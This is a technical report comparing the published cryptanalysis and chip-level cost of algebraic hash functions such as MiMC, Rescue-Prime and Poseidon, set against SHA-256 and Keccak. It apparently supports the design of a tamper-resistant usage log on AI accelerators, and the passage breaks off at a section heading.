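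Bariant, Boeuf and colleagues (2024) found in *The Algebraic FreeLunch* that the natural equations for Griffin, Anemoi and Arion can already form a Gröbner basis if the attacker orders the terms suitably. The attacker can then skip the first stage of the usual attack, which the designers had counted on being slow. This challenges the security of some full-round versions of all three hashes. The researchers also solved the equations for seven of Griffin's ten rounds in under four hours on one core, using a technique that bypasses the first three of those seven.

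Yang and colleagues then estimated that an attack on all 21 rounds of one version of Anemoi would take 2¹¹⁰·¹ operations, which is below its claimed security level of 127 bits. They ran the attack on eight rounds in about 11 hours. By 2025, *Improved Resultant Attack against AOP* had reported solutions for 11 rounds of Anemoi and eight of Griffin, and concluded that most versions of Griffin, Arion and Anemoi fall short of their claimed security.

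Rescue has resisted attacks better largely because it computes more roots per round, which also makes it slow on a chip. The attacked version of Anemoi adds one unknown per round, and the degree of the final polynomial grows fivefold each round, to about 2⁴⁹ after 21 rounds. Rescue-Prime with three elements adds three unknowns per round, so even with an exponent of 3 the degree grows 27-fold each round.

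*Why do all these primitives defined over rings/prime fields get broken* (Perrin, 2026) lists five hashes that were designed for zero-knowledge proofs and have full-round attacks: Jarvis, Griffin, Anemoi, Arion and the first version of Skyscraper. The attacks on all but Skyscraper work by solving equations. Neither MiMC nor Rescue is on the list, but Rescue belongs to the group of hashes that attacks have damaged most.

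Most of the attacks constrain a single output element, which matches Rescue-Prime over BN254, where one element holds the whole digest. Versions over smaller primes spread the digest over several elements, which had made them harder to attack. *The Algebraic CheapLunch* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 methods to these versions. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) returned to single-output attacks on permutations with roots. Because the attacks are still developing, a designer considering Rescue-Prime should check the latest results before fixing the number of rounds.

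### Is MiMC the most mature?

MiMC's age is a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break it. It dates from 2016, making it the oldest of the algebraic hashes compared here, and applications on Ethereum have used it for years. But much of the later work on MiMC, including the full-round attack and *On the Algebraic Degree of Iterated Power Functions* (Bouvier, Canteaut and Perrin, 2022), concerns binary fields. The 2024 and 2025 papers on attacks using resultants focused on Rescue-Prime, Anemoi and similar designs, and the largest recent bounty programme was for Poseidon.

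This neglect is partly a good sign, because the recent advances are better ways to handle many unknowns, and MiMC can be described with only one. As Eichlseder and colleagues recount, researchers noticed in 2019 that MiMC's equations form a Gröbner basis without any computation, but the resulting polynomial was still far too large to solve. FreeLunch gave attackers a Gröbner basis for Griffin and Arion just as easily, an advantage that MiMC was designed to withstand from the start.

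MiMC has the simplest security argument of the algebraic hashes, but it isn't the most thoroughly tested. Its main weakness is that cryptanalysts have paid little attention to complete MiMC hashes over prime fields, especially in the Miyaguchi–Preneel mode that suits a log. Rescue-Prime has had more scrutiny recently, which has reduced its known security margin.

In the table, "in theory" means that researchers calculated how much work the attack takes but did not run it at full size. The two BN254 entries for MiMC are estimates from Bariant and colleagues' formula.

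| Function | Rounds specified | Best attack | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMC cipher, 129-bit binary field | 82 | All 82, 2¹²²·⁶⁴ time, in theory | Eichlseder and colleagues, 2020 |
| Feistel-MiMC cipher, n-bit key | Any number | All, 2^(n/2) time, in theory | Bonnetain, 2019 |
| Feistel-MiMC permutation, 64-bit prime | 82 | 19, run in 23 hours | Bariant and colleagues, 2022 |
| MiMC-7, BN254 | 91 | 39, just under 2¹²⁸, in theory | Formula from 2022 |
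| MiMCSponge, BN254 | 220 | About 48, just under 2¹²⁸, in theory | Formula from 2022 |
| Rescue-Prime, 3 elements, cubes | 18 | 6, run | *Improved Resultant Attack against AOP*, 2025 |
| Griffin | 10 in the tested version | All in some versions, in theory; 8 run | *The Algebraic Freelunch*, 2024; *Improved Resultant Attack against AOP*, 2025 |
| Arion | Varies | All in some versions, in theory | *The Algebraic Freelunch*, 2024 |
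| Anemoi | 21 in the attacked version | All 21, 2¹¹⁰·¹ time, in theory; 11 run | Yang and colleagues, 2024; *Improved Resultant Attack against AOP*, 2025 |

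## Attacks on Poseidon and Poseidon2

Nobody has published a collision or preimage for a full version of Poseidon or Poseidon2 with properly generated parameters, but attacks on shortened versions improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. These attacks are more effective against the wider versions of Poseidon2 than against the original Poseidon. Much of this research exists because the Ethereum Foundation offered to pay for it.

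### The Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative

The Initiative began in November 2024 with $500,000 for bounties, awards and research grants, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Cryptanalysis Bounties and Research Grants* (2024). The Foundation wanted about two years of concentrated scrutiny before Ethereum came to depend on Poseidon. In August 2026, one of its researchers said it was abandoning that plan. By May 2026, Khovratovich put the total budget at more than $1.5 million. That figure is an upper limit on spending, and Ivezic (2026) notes in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that the Foundation has not published how much it spent.

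Khovratovich co-designed Poseidon and is one of the three people who run the Initiative. He says Poseidon's designers take no part in grant and bounty decisions. The advisory board includes Ron Rothblum, who co-invented the Flock prover and argues against algebraic hashes.

The first bounties, worth up to $130,000, were for CICO solutions on shortened versions and closed on 1 December 2025. Over the 31-bit primes, competitors had to force two elements to zero in both the input and the output of the permutation, because trial and error is enough to force one. The table combines Khovratovich's list of claims with the versions described in *Solving CICO-2 bounty instances of Poseidon* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2025).

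| Function and prime | State and S-box | Full version | Furthest version solved | Unsolved at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, BLS12-381 (255 bits) | 3 elements, x⁵ | 8 full, 57 partial | 6 full, 9 partial | 6 full with 11 or 16 partial |
| Poseidon2, Goldilocks | 8 elements, x⁷ | 8 full, 22 partial | 6 full, 10 partial | 6 full, 13 partial |
| Poseidon2, Mersenne31 | 16 elements, x⁵ | 8 full, 12 partial | 6 full, 4 partial | None |
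| Poseidon2, KoalaBear | 16 elements, x³ | 8 full, 20 partial | 6 full, 4 partial | None |

The three unsolved versions carried $40,000 in prizes. All the versions had at most six full rounds, so even the hardest were much weaker than the real functions.

A second set of bounties, worth $150,000, opened in 2026 for the original Poseidon over KoalaBear, with 16 elements and six full rounds. By early May, one competitor had claimed the CICO prize for six partial rounds, and another solution, for eight, was awaiting a decision. Ivezic reports that the organisers verified a further solution in July. Competitors in a separate contest looked for a polynomial equation that the hash's outputs always satisfy. Such an equation would show that the function is not ideal, but would not help anyone forge a record. By late July, the best result in that contest covered six full and 12 partial rounds.

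### Finding roots faster

Solving a CICO problem with one fixed element means finding a root of a single polynomial. A shortcut like the one used against Rescue-Prime lets the attacker skip the first round, so for Poseidon with fifth powers, six full rounds and eight partial rounds, the polynomial has degree 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. Bak and colleagues solved that version in eight hours using 250 GB of memory. Adding one more partial round raised this to eight and a half days and 1.3 TB.

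They used the standard root-finding method. Two other teams independently found a faster one based on the Graeffe transform. This classical technique replaces a polynomial with another whose roots are the squares of the original roots. The two papers are *Attacking Poseidon via Graeffe-Based Root-Finding over NTT-Friendly Fields* (Sanso and Vitto, 2025) and *Breaking Poseidon Challenges with Graeffe Transforms* (Zhao and Ding, 2025).

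The polynomial P(z) = z² + 2z + 50 from the three-round MiMC example has roots 30 and 69 modulo 101. The transform multiplies P(z) by P(−z), which leaves only even powers, z⁴ + 96z² + 76, and then replaces z² with z to give z² + 96z + 76. The new roots are 92 and 14, the squares of 30 and 69. A second transform gives z² + 26z + 19, with roots 81 and 95.

Each Graeffe transform keeps the polynomial's degree the same but reduces the number of possible roots. There are 100 nonzero elements modulo 101 but only 25 fourth powers, so after two transforms the attacker has 25 candidates to test. *Breaking Poseidon with Graeffe* (Sanso, 2025) describes an attack that repeats the transform until the number of candidates is only two to four times the degree, then tests them all at once with a fast Fourier transform. A version of the method also tracks the polynomial's derivative, which lets the attacker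 recover the root 30 from its fourth power, 81, even though 3 has the same fourth power. The method works best when p − 1 has many small factors. Designers of proof systems prefer such primes because they make the prover's Fourier transforms fast.

Zhao and Ding report that their attack ran about 8,000 times faster than earlier attacks and used about 1/22 of the memory. The two teams later merged their work. Their joint paper, which Ding presented at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, found that Poseidon is still secure with standard parameters, 紫牛新闻 reported in *西交利物浦大学学者研究登上密码学顶会* (2026).

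These savings let an attacker break only a few more rounds, because each extra partial round makes the polynomial five times larger. An 8,000-fold speed-up is enough for five extra rounds, but a 22-fold saving in memory is enough for fewer than two. The unsolved version with 11 partial rounds has a polynomial of degree 5¹⁶, whose coefficients alone fill nearly 5 terabytes. Zhao and Ding found that the main obstacle was moving data in and out of memory. They proved that the effort this takes grows as the 4/3 power of the polynomial's size, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas the usual estimates assume it grows almost in proportion to the size. Those estimates therefore make attacks on versions with many rounds look easier than they are.

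### Two unknowns at once

With two fixed elements, the attacker has two polynomials in two unknowns, x and y. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026), in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*, solved these with resultants. For example, the equations x + y = 10 and xy = 21 have the resultant y² − 10y + 21, which is zero when y is 3 or 7. For much larger polynomials, they rebuilt the resultant from its values at many points, as Yang and colleagues did for Rescue-Prime.

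| Shortened Poseidon2 | Foundation's estimate | Team's estimate | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoalaBear, 4 full and 1 partial | 2³² | 2¹⁹·⁶ | 0.11 seconds | 6 MB |
| KoalaBear, 4 full and 3 partial | 2⁴¹ | 2³⁰·⁶ | 1.55 seconds | 611 MB |
| KoalaBear, 6 full and 4 partial | 2⁴⁵ | 2⁴³ | 2.6 hours | 10 TB |
| Mersenne31, 6 full and 1 partial | 2⁴⁵ | 2³⁷·⁵ | 40 hours | 5.4 GB |

The Foundation had based its estimates on Gröbner basis attacks, which are much slower here. The team also noticed, but could not explain, that partial rounds give less protection than expected. When the S-box cubes its input, each full round multiplies the resultant's degree by nine, but each partial round multiplies it only by three.

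Extrapolating to the full KoalaBear version gives about 2¹⁰⁵ operations. Trying inputs until two elements are zero takes only about 2⁶², so the attack in this form is useless against the full function. A forger would also have to match all eight elements of a digest, which means solving for many more unknowns.

### Keeping the S-box input constant

If an attacker uses only inputs that all give a partial round's S-box the same value, the round becomes linear on those inputs and does not raise the degree. Cryptographers call such a set of inputs a subspace trail.

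The toy Poseidon round with cubes modulo 101 has such a trail. In the earlier example, one partial round turned the state 0, 7, 39 into 69, 71, 3. Adding 10 to the record and subtracting 10 from the previous digest gives 0, 17, 29, which becomes 69, 81, 94. The first element is unchanged, the second is still 10 higher, and the third is still 10 lower modulo 101. With this matrix, the same thing happens in every partial round. The designers' matrix test is meant to detect this defect. If the last entry in the matrix is 3 instead of 2, the trail lasts only two partial rounds.

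*Revisiting Linear Subspace Trails in Poseidon* (Li and Wang, 2026) gives a general limit for matrices without that defect. For a state of t elements, a trail covers at most t − 1 partial rounds. The attacker must also give up one free input element for each round covered. In a sponge, the number of elements available for this is the rate minus the size of the digest or the capacity, whichever is smaller. The three-element version has one available, so a trail removes one of its 57 partial rounds. A KoalaBear version with 24 elements, a capacity of eight and a digest of eight has eight available, enough to cover eight of its 23 partial rounds.

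In 2025, Grassi and colleagues combined these trails with Gröbner basis methods. They found errors in Poseidon's original security analysis, which gave too few rounds for some versions and too many for others. However, they confirmed its overall security against the attacks they studied.

A year later, *Beyond Linear Subspace Trails* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2026) doubled the number of partial rounds a trail can cover by allowing nonlinear relations between the inputs. For several versions that Grassi and colleagues had analysed, the new method reaches or exceeds the recommended number of partial rounds. These results are calculations of the work needed, not actual solutions, and they depend on a formula for the work of computing a Gröbner basis. If the formula is right, those versions have no margin left in their partial rounds.

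Sanso and Vitto (2026) introduced degree annihilation in *Top Gun*. It lowers the polynomial degree by making the highest powers cancel, without removing any rounds. Suppose the value entering an S-box is (x + 1)³ + (y + 2)³. If the attacker considers only inputs with y = −x, the x³ terms cancel, leaving 9x² − 9x + 9. The S-box then cubes this, giving degree 6 instead of 9. Sanso and Vitto combined this with round skipping to attack shortened versions with two fixed elements. They state that the recommended parameters remain unbroken.

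### Skipping full rounds in Poseidon2

Full rounds are harder to bypass than partial rounds because they apply an S-box to every element. But in the wider versions of Poseidon2, the full-round matrix is not MDS, and its repeated four-by-four blocks keep some changes from spreading to the whole state.

The 16-element version divides its state into four groups of four elements. If an attacker adds 10 to the first element of one group and subtracts 10 from the first element of another, the effects on the other two groups cancel, so only eight of the 16 elements change. An MDS matrix would change at least 15.

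*Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026) exploits this structure to skip more rounds. According to Khovratovich, each skipped round uses up four free elements, so the attack can skip about t/4 full rounds on a state of t elements. For one recommended version with 128-bit security, the collision attack takes 2¹⁰⁶ times less work than the best earlier algebraic attack. That version still meets its security claim, because the earlier attack needed far more work than the claim requires.

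The attack is also stronger against the hash's modes than against the bare permutation. Merz and Rodríguez García found that finding preimages for Poseidon2 can take less work than solving the corresponding CICO problem, which many designers had used to measure security. Their proposed fix does not slow the function down, but a log that used it would produce different digests from existing Poseidon2 libraries.

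The Foundation responded by switching its 2026 bounties to the original Poseidon. Khovratovich has since given an informal proof that no attack of this type can skip four rounds of a function with an MDS matrix. It is still unknown whether one can skip three. The three-element Poseidon2 has an MDS matrix in its full rounds, so the cancellation between groups cannot occur there.

### What "28 of 31 rounds" means

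*How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, October 2026) reports an attack on 28 of 31 rounds of Poseidon over KoalaBear with 24 elements. How close this is to a full break depends on which rounds are missing. The full function has four opening full rounds, 23 partial rounds and four closing full rounds, and the attacked version omits three of the opening rounds.

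With one opening round, the attacker can use the free input elements to make that round and the next 22 partial rounds linear. By that count, only one partial round and four full rounds still raise the degree, which reaches just 3⁵, or 243. With two opening rounds, the attacker has to use some free elements to get past the second one, which leaves fewer to linearize the partial rounds.

| Opening full | Partial | Closing full | Total | Result with one fixed element |
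|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 4 | 31 | Full function, no attack |
| 1 | 23 | 4 | 28 | Attack reported |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 20 | Attack reported |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 | Estimated at 2¹²¹ operations |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | Gröbner basis computed in under 5 minutes |

Restoring one opening round thus reduces the attack's reach from 28 rounds to 20, or from 25 to 15 with two fixed elements. The computation in the last row ran on a server with 96 threads. It included no closing rounds, and computing a Gröbner basis is only the first stage of finding a solution.

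The usual formula puts the 2¹²¹ computation at 2⁵⁶⁰, so it can greatly overestimate the work of an attacker who chooses the equations well. Bhati and colleagues support this with the five-minute computation, on a version that the usual estimates had placed far out of reach. A designer should not count such an estimate as a security margin. The technique also works for any MDS matrix and any round constants, so switching from Poseidon2 back to Poseidon does not prevent it.

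### A partial collision on the full function

The Initiative's largest prize fund, $992,000, was for collisions in the original Poseidon with all its rounds. The function works on 16 KoalaBear field elements in compression mode. Competitors could match just part of the digest, and the prize doubled with each extra matching element. Someone claimed the first prize on 6 April 2026 by finding two inputs whose outputs agree in three elements.

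Brute force can do the same, so this does not reveal a weakness. Three 31-bit elements hold 93 bits, so a birthday search needs about 2⁴⁶·⁵ (100 trillion) hash calls. The supercomputer search for a preimage of five-round Keccak took about 20,000 times as many.

| Matching elements | Prize | Work for a birthday search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $32,000 (claimed) | 2⁴⁶·⁵ |
| 4 | $64,000 | 2⁶² |
| 5 | $128,000 | 2⁷⁷·⁵ |
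| 6 | $256,000 | 2⁹³ |
| 7 | $512,000 | 2¹⁰⁸·⁵ |

A supercomputer could find a four-element collision, so one would not prove a weakness either. A five-element collision would be strong evidence of a weakness. If a log's digest has eight elements, an attacker would need to match all eight, which takes about 2¹²⁴ calls by brute force. The prize was due to run until January 2029, but the Foundation paused it on 1 August 2026.

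### Matrices built to fit the constants

The only collision on a full-round version of Poseidon requires the attacker to choose part of the function. In *Midpoint Reset*, Jo (2026) kept the round constants of the 28-round KoalaBear version fixed and designed an MDS matrix that produces a collision in all 16 output elements. The matrix passes the tests that Poseidon's designers prescribe.

Jo tracks two inputs through the permutation by their midpoint and half their difference. For example, 12 and 2 have midpoint 7 and half-difference 5. Adding a constant of −7 turns them into 5 and −5, whose cubes, 125 and −125, are also opposites. The midpoint is still zero after the S-box, so Jo only has to control the half-difference. The next round constant moves the midpoint away from zero again, so Jo designed the matrix to send the midpoint, in every second round, to a value that the following constant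 cancels. At the end, compression mode adds each input to its output, and the remaining differences disappear.

In *Slipway*, Vitto (2026) used a similar freedom to solve a CICO problem on the same full version. The rigged matrix carries a chosen family of inputs through the four opening full rounds and 14 partial rounds without raising the degree. The final polynomials therefore have degree 3¹⁰ (59,049) instead of 3²⁸ (about 23 trillion). Vitto found a solution with two elements fixed at zero. This matrix also passes the designers' tests.

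Neither result affects a version whose matrix comes from an honest generator. Both results matter to a usage log because the parties may not trust each other. Suppose two rival states agree on the round constants and leave the matrix to a technical committee that one of them controls. That state could build in a collision that the other state's experts would not find with the standard tests. Exploiting Jo's collision would still require a chip to log one of two particular inputs, and an unpredictable secret number prevents this. But a state that can plant this weakness might also be able to plant a more useful one.

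The parties can guard against this by deriving the constants and the matrix together from one public seed, with a published program that both sides run. Nobody can then fit the matrix to the constants. Trying many seeds would hardly help a cheat, because a rigged matrix has to satisfy exact equations that a random one would almost never meet. A simpler option is to adopt parameters that were already in wide use before the dispute. SHA-256 and Keccak avoid the problem because NIST has fixed every constant.

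### What AI models have found

In publicly reported work, AI models have so far improved attacks on Poseidon only slightly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had improved attacks on Poseidon, the cipher Salsa20 and the old hash SHA-1, each by less than a factor of ten. The company did not release the details. The paper also described major results on the signature scheme HAWK and on shortened AES, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing.

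A factor of ten corresponds to fewer than two rounds of Poseidon with fifth powers, or about two with cubes. Ivezic finds the result mildly reassuring, since the same model weakened HAWK far more. But Anthropic called this work preliminary, and one model's modest result in July is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. AI cryptanalysis has continued to improve. In November, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that an internal model had found practical collisions in Waterfall and Blender, two unsuccessful candidates from the SHA-3 competition. Each collision took under three seconds to find on a single processor core.

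### The margin that remains for a log

For the original Poseidon with three elements over BN254, the best known attack is still root finding. The largest comparable version anyone has solved has 15 of the 65 rounds. By the formula used for MiMC's margins, root finding can break up to 48 rounds in just under 2¹²⁸ operations, which leaves a margin of 17 rounds, or 26%. Counting memory access as Zhao and Ding do lowers the number of breakable rounds to about 42. By the designers' more cautious formula, the attack can break 57 rounds, which leaves a margin of only eight. Each estimate assumes the attacker can handle polynomials far too large for any computer to store.

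The newer techniques barely affect this version because they all use up free input elements, and a forger who needs a particular record has none to spare. The same is true for Rescue-Prime.

The proof system may be a greater problem for 254-bit Poseidon than the attacks on the hash. On 6 December 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported the Foundation's warning that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash uses MiMC rather than Poseidon, and its proofs rely on the BN254 curve, so the warning more likely concerns the curve than a hash. If BN254 proofs are no longer trustworthy, designers will have less reason to use 254-bit Poseidon. Many would move to hash-based proof systems over 31-bit primes, where Poseidon needs states of 16 or 24 elements.

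A wider state gives a forger more input elements to choose. Over KoalaBear, the 16-byte secret number fills about four elements and the previous digest fills eight. A forger who fixes the time, count and sequence number can therefore still choose about 12 elements. Matching an eight-element digest uses up eight of them, which leaves about four for trails or skipped rounds. A designer could remove this freedom by deriving the secret number from a key that the chip has committed to and checking the derivation in the proof.

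The original Poseidon's security margin is harder to state for small primes. Competitors have solved a 16-element KoalaBear version with half of the 28 rounds, and no published method gets through all four opening full rounds with an honestly generated matrix. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"*, which describes a study funded by the Foundation, says that the most relevant practical versions showed no sign of weakness to algebraic attacks, but some others were weaker than earlier analysis had predicted. According to Ivezic, the Foundation's call for research grants described existing estimates of the computation needed for Gröbner basis attacks as very imprecise. A log that must stay secure for decades should therefore use more than the recommended number of rounds.

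Provers that use Poseidon internally may also derive their random challenges from it, which raises a separate concern. In *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026) tried to forge proofs by solving equations for the hash and the verifier's checks together. They produced no meaningful forgery, even when Poseidon had far fewer rounds. This is limited reassurance, because they often hit practical computing limits before they could determine whether a solution existed.

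Poseidon2's security depends on its state size. With three elements, it has the same S-boxes and number of rounds as Poseidon and an MDS matrix in its full rounds, so its margin against root finding is about the same. With 16 or 24 elements, the block structure gives attackers an extra way to skip full rounds, which are hard to bypass with subspace restriction. Ivezic reports that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said in February 2026 that Poseidon2's problems would require either extra rounds or a return to Poseidon. In the KoalaBear benchmark, Poseidon took 20% longer to prove than Poseidon2, a small slowdown for a log that may need just two hash calls per accelerator.

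## Building each hash into a chip

A log needs so few hash calls that speed matters less than chip area, how hard the circuit is to check, and how well it withstands tampering. Most published hardware is designed for network equipment or provers that compute millions of hashes a second, and it is far larger than a log needs.

### SHA-256 and Keccak in standard cells

Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, which are ready-made gates and one-bit memory elements. They usually give a circuit's area in gate equivalents, each the area of a two-input NAND gate. The University of Electro-Communications' *SHA-3 FPGA Implementation* lists several versions of each hash in the same 90-nanometre cell library.

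| Hash | Gates | Maximum clock | Cycles per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, smallest | 8,230 | 209 MHz | 72 |
| SHA-256, largest | 18,677 | 735 MHz | 68 |
| Keccak, smallest | 25,167 | 356 MHz | 24 |
| Keccak, largest | 55,900 | 1,031 MHz | 24 |

At a modest 100 MHz, the smallest SHA-256 core would take 1.4 microseconds to finish the two compressions needed for each log link, and the smallest Keccak core would take 0.24 microseconds to finish the one permutation it needs.

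These areas come from synthesis, the stage when software picks the gates, before it places and wires them. Gürkaynak, Gaj and colleagues went on to have a chip made with two versions of each hash, which they describe in *Lessons Learned from Designing a 65 nm ASIC*. Their SHA-256 cores took 24,300 and 25,140 gates, and their Keccak cores 46,310 and 80,650. These areas leave out padding and most input and output registers, and they warn that results after layout can differ from synthesis by up to 50%. In their simulations at the same data rate, SHA-256 used 9 to 12 milliwatts and Keccak 8 to 10. Either hash would use about 4 nanojoules per log link.

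Keccak is larger partly because it has to store 1,600 bits, while SHA-256 stores about 1,024 for its chaining value, working words and message schedule. In the smaller core of each hash, the memory elements take up about seven gate equivalents per bit. A designer can shrink Keccak by keeping the state outside the core. SHA-3 Zoo's *SHA-3 Hardware Implementations* includes a 5,000-gate core that works on the state in system memory and takes 3,870 cycles per permutation, or only 19 microseconds at its 200 MHz clock. But any software that can write to that memory could change the state halfway through a hash, so keeping the state in the core is worth the extra gates when the log has to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

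On a large AI chip, neither hash takes up a noticeable area. A NAND gate has four transistors, so a 50,000-gate Keccak core has roughly 200,000, while an H100 has 80 billion. Even if a designer adopted Ansari's most distributed metering scheme and gave each of a thousand small security blocks its own Keccak core, the cores would account for about 0.25% of the chip's transistors.

### Hash engines that chips already contain

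Many chips need no new circuit for a standard hash because they already have one for checking their firmware at start-up. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has one block for SHA-256 and another for Keccak. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched, is an open-source security block for data-centre chips. It has engines for SHA-256 and for its relatives SHA-384 and SHA-512, which produce longer hashes and use 64-bit words. Newer versions also have a Keccak core, inside an accelerator for ML-DSA signatures.

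Nvidia's H100 can sign an attestation report, which a remote party can use to check what firmware the GPU is running. The signature uses SHA-384 and a 384-bit elliptic curve. The GPU can therefore compute SHA-384, but it may do so without a dedicated engine, and any engine it has may not be available to logging firmware.

A SHA-384 engine would suit the log reasonably well. Its blocks are 128 bytes long, so a 31-byte record, a 48-byte digest and the padding fit into one. Each compression has 80 steps on 64-bit words, compared with 64 steps on 32-bit words in SHA-256, so it needs about 2.5 times as many constraints. A SHA-256 link takes two compressions, so proving a SHA-384 link takes about a quarter more constraints.

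None of these security blocks has an engine for MiMC, Rescue or Poseidon. A designer who wants to use one of these hashes has to add a circuit, write firmware, or use a multiplier from another part of the chip.

### How a chip multiplies in a prime field

Nearly all the work in an algebraic hash is modular multiplication, which means multiplying two field elements and taking the remainder after division by the prime p. Division is slow in hardware, so designers use methods that avoid it.

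The smallest circuit is bit-serial. It reads one number a bit at a time, starting with the lowest. If the bit is 1, it adds the other number to a running total. It then doubles the other number, and whenever a result reaches p, it subtracts p. This is how it multiplies 46 by 46 modulo 101:

| Bit read | Running total | Other number, doubled | Bits still to read, as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 46 | 46 |
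| 0 | 0 | 92 | 23 |
| 1 | 92 | 83 | 11 |
| 1 | 74 | 65 | 5 |
| 1 | 38 | 29 | 2 |
| 0 | 38 | 58 | 1 |
| 1 | 96 | 15 | 0 |

The answer is 96. The circuit needs only adders and registers, but a 254-bit multiplication takes 254 clock cycles.

Barrett's method computes the full product and then estimates how many times p goes into it, using two extra multiplications and some shifts instead of a division. The designer stores 2¹⁴ / 101, rounded down to 162, in advance. The product is 2,116. Dropping its lowest six bits leaves 33, and 33 × 162 is 5,346. Dropping the lowest eight bits of that gives the estimate, 20, and the remainder is 2,116 − 20 × 101 = 96. The estimate can be slightly too low, so the circuit may have to subtract p once or twice more.

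Montgomery's method removes the low bits of the product instead of the high ones. The circuit adds a multiple of p chosen to make the lowest seven bits zero, then drops them. Here 2,116 + 12 × 101 is 3,328, which is 26 × 128. The result, 26, is the right answer divided by 128 in the field. To compensate, the chip multiplies every number by 128 before it starts and removes the factor at the end.

*AMAZE* (Ahmed, Sheybani et al., 2024) rejected Montgomery's method for its MiMC hardware because of the overhead of converting numbers into and out of Montgomery form. That objection is weak for a hash, because a MiMC-7 call has 364 multiplications but needs only three conversions, for its two inputs and one output. The designer can store the constants already converted.

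*ZKPU* (Ku, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Montgomery's method in an accelerator that must handle fields from 64 to 768 bits. The accelerator splits each number into 64-bit words and computes the result one word at a time, so the same small multipliers can serve all these field sizes.

### Time per link with one small multiplier

The time per log link on a bit-serial circuit is the number of field multiplications times 254 cycles, at 100 MHz. The last column gives the estimated time for the same work in firmware on a 32-bit processor core at the same clock speed.

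| Hash | Multiplications per link | Bit-serial circuit | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon2, 16 elements, BabyBear | 681 (31-bit) | 0.21 ms | about 0.2 ms |
| Poseidon2, 3 elements, BN254 | 243 | 0.62 ms | 3 ms |
| MiMC-7 | 364 | 0.92 ms | 5 ms |
| Poseidon, 3 elements, BN254 | 828 | 2.1 ms | 11 ms |
| MiMCSponge | 1,320 | 3.4 ms | 18 ms |
| Rescue-Prime, 3 elements, BN254 | about 16,300 | 41 ms | 220 ms |

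Of Poseidon's 828 multiplications, 243 are in the S-boxes and 585 are in the matrix, which uses nine in each of the 65 rounds. Poseidon2's simpler matrices eliminate the matrix's multiplications over BN254, but the BabyBear version still needs some. Campa and colleagues count nine in each partial round.

Rescue-Prime is slow because each call computes 42 fifth roots, at about 380 multiplications each.

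Even Rescue-Prime would keep its circuit busy for less than 0.1% of each minute, but its hashing time could matter when someone cuts the power. If the last save includes hashing a final record, the backup capacitor that O'Gara and colleagues suggest has to keep the chip running for 41 milliseconds with Rescue-Prime but only about a microsecond with SHA-256. The chip could avoid this by saving the raw counter and hashing it after the restart.

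### What researchers have built on FPGAs

The bit-serial estimate agrees well with a real design. Ahmed and colleagues built several versions of MiMC-7 on FPGAs. The smallest, AMZ-3, has two bit-serial multipliers, so each seventh power takes as long as three multiplications. The estimate for 91 rounds is therefore 69,342 cycles, and the circuit takes 72,028. It draws 1.2 watts for about half a millisecond per hash, which averages about 9 microwatts at one hash per minute.

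*Gotta Hash 'Em All! Accelerating Hash Functions for Zero-Knowledge Proof Applications* (Sheybani, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes HashEmAll, a set of designs that includes Rescue-Prime over BN254. Campa and colleagues built small-field versions of Poseidon and Poseidon2 to compare with their own new hash. An FPGA has lookup tables, which act as small pieces of programmable logic, and a limited number of built-in multipliers called DSPs.

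| Design | Clock | Lookup tables | DSPs | Time for one hash | Hashes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMC-7, AMZ-3 | 151 MHz | 7,391 | 0 | 476 µs | 2,102 |
| MiMC-7, AMZ-1 | 128 MHz | 41,227 | 226 | 38 µs | 346,000 |
| Rescue-Prime, HashEmAll, smaller | 100 MHz | 128,519 | 1,761 | about 730 µs | 17,800 |
| Rescue-Prime, HashEmAll, faster | 100 MHz | 161,644 | 3,522 | about 475 µs | 27,400 |
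| Poseidon, Goldilocks, 8 elements | 464 MHz | 652,054 | 4,128 | 4.4 µs | 464 million |
| Poseidon2, Goldilocks, 8 elements | 456 MHz | 517,661 | 4,128 | 4.7 µs | 456 million |
| Poseidon, BabyBear, 16 elements | 400 MHz | 665,775 | 1,692 | 3.1 µs | 400 million |
| Poseidon2, BabyBear, 16 elements | 415 MHz | 399,479 | 2,043 | 3.9 µs | 415 million |

The lookup tables of different manufacturers are not the same size, so only large differences in that column mean much.

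Sheybani and colleagues report average times of 56 and 36.5 microseconds per Rescue-Prime hash for their two designs, measured over batches of 13 hashes in progress at once. A single hash takes nearly as long as the whole batch. An AMD Ryzen processor takes 415 microseconds per hash, so a log that hashes one record at a time would gain no speed from either design.

The designs by Campa and colleagues lay out every round as separate circuitry, so a new hash can enter in every clock cycle.

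TRIDENT is an FPGA accelerator for Poseidon, built for the Filecoin storage network. It works in a 255-bit field and reuses one round's circuitry for all the rounds. *AcclMT*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, reports a speed of 0.99 million three-element hashes a second at 100 MHz. A single hash takes about 0.13 milliseconds because each round occupies the pipeline for about 200 cycles. Liu and colleagues estimate that nearly half of TRIDENT's multipliers are idle most of the time, since a partial round uses only one S-box. A log circuit with a single multiplier avoids this waste because it can do the multiplications one after another.

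### Poseidon in silicon

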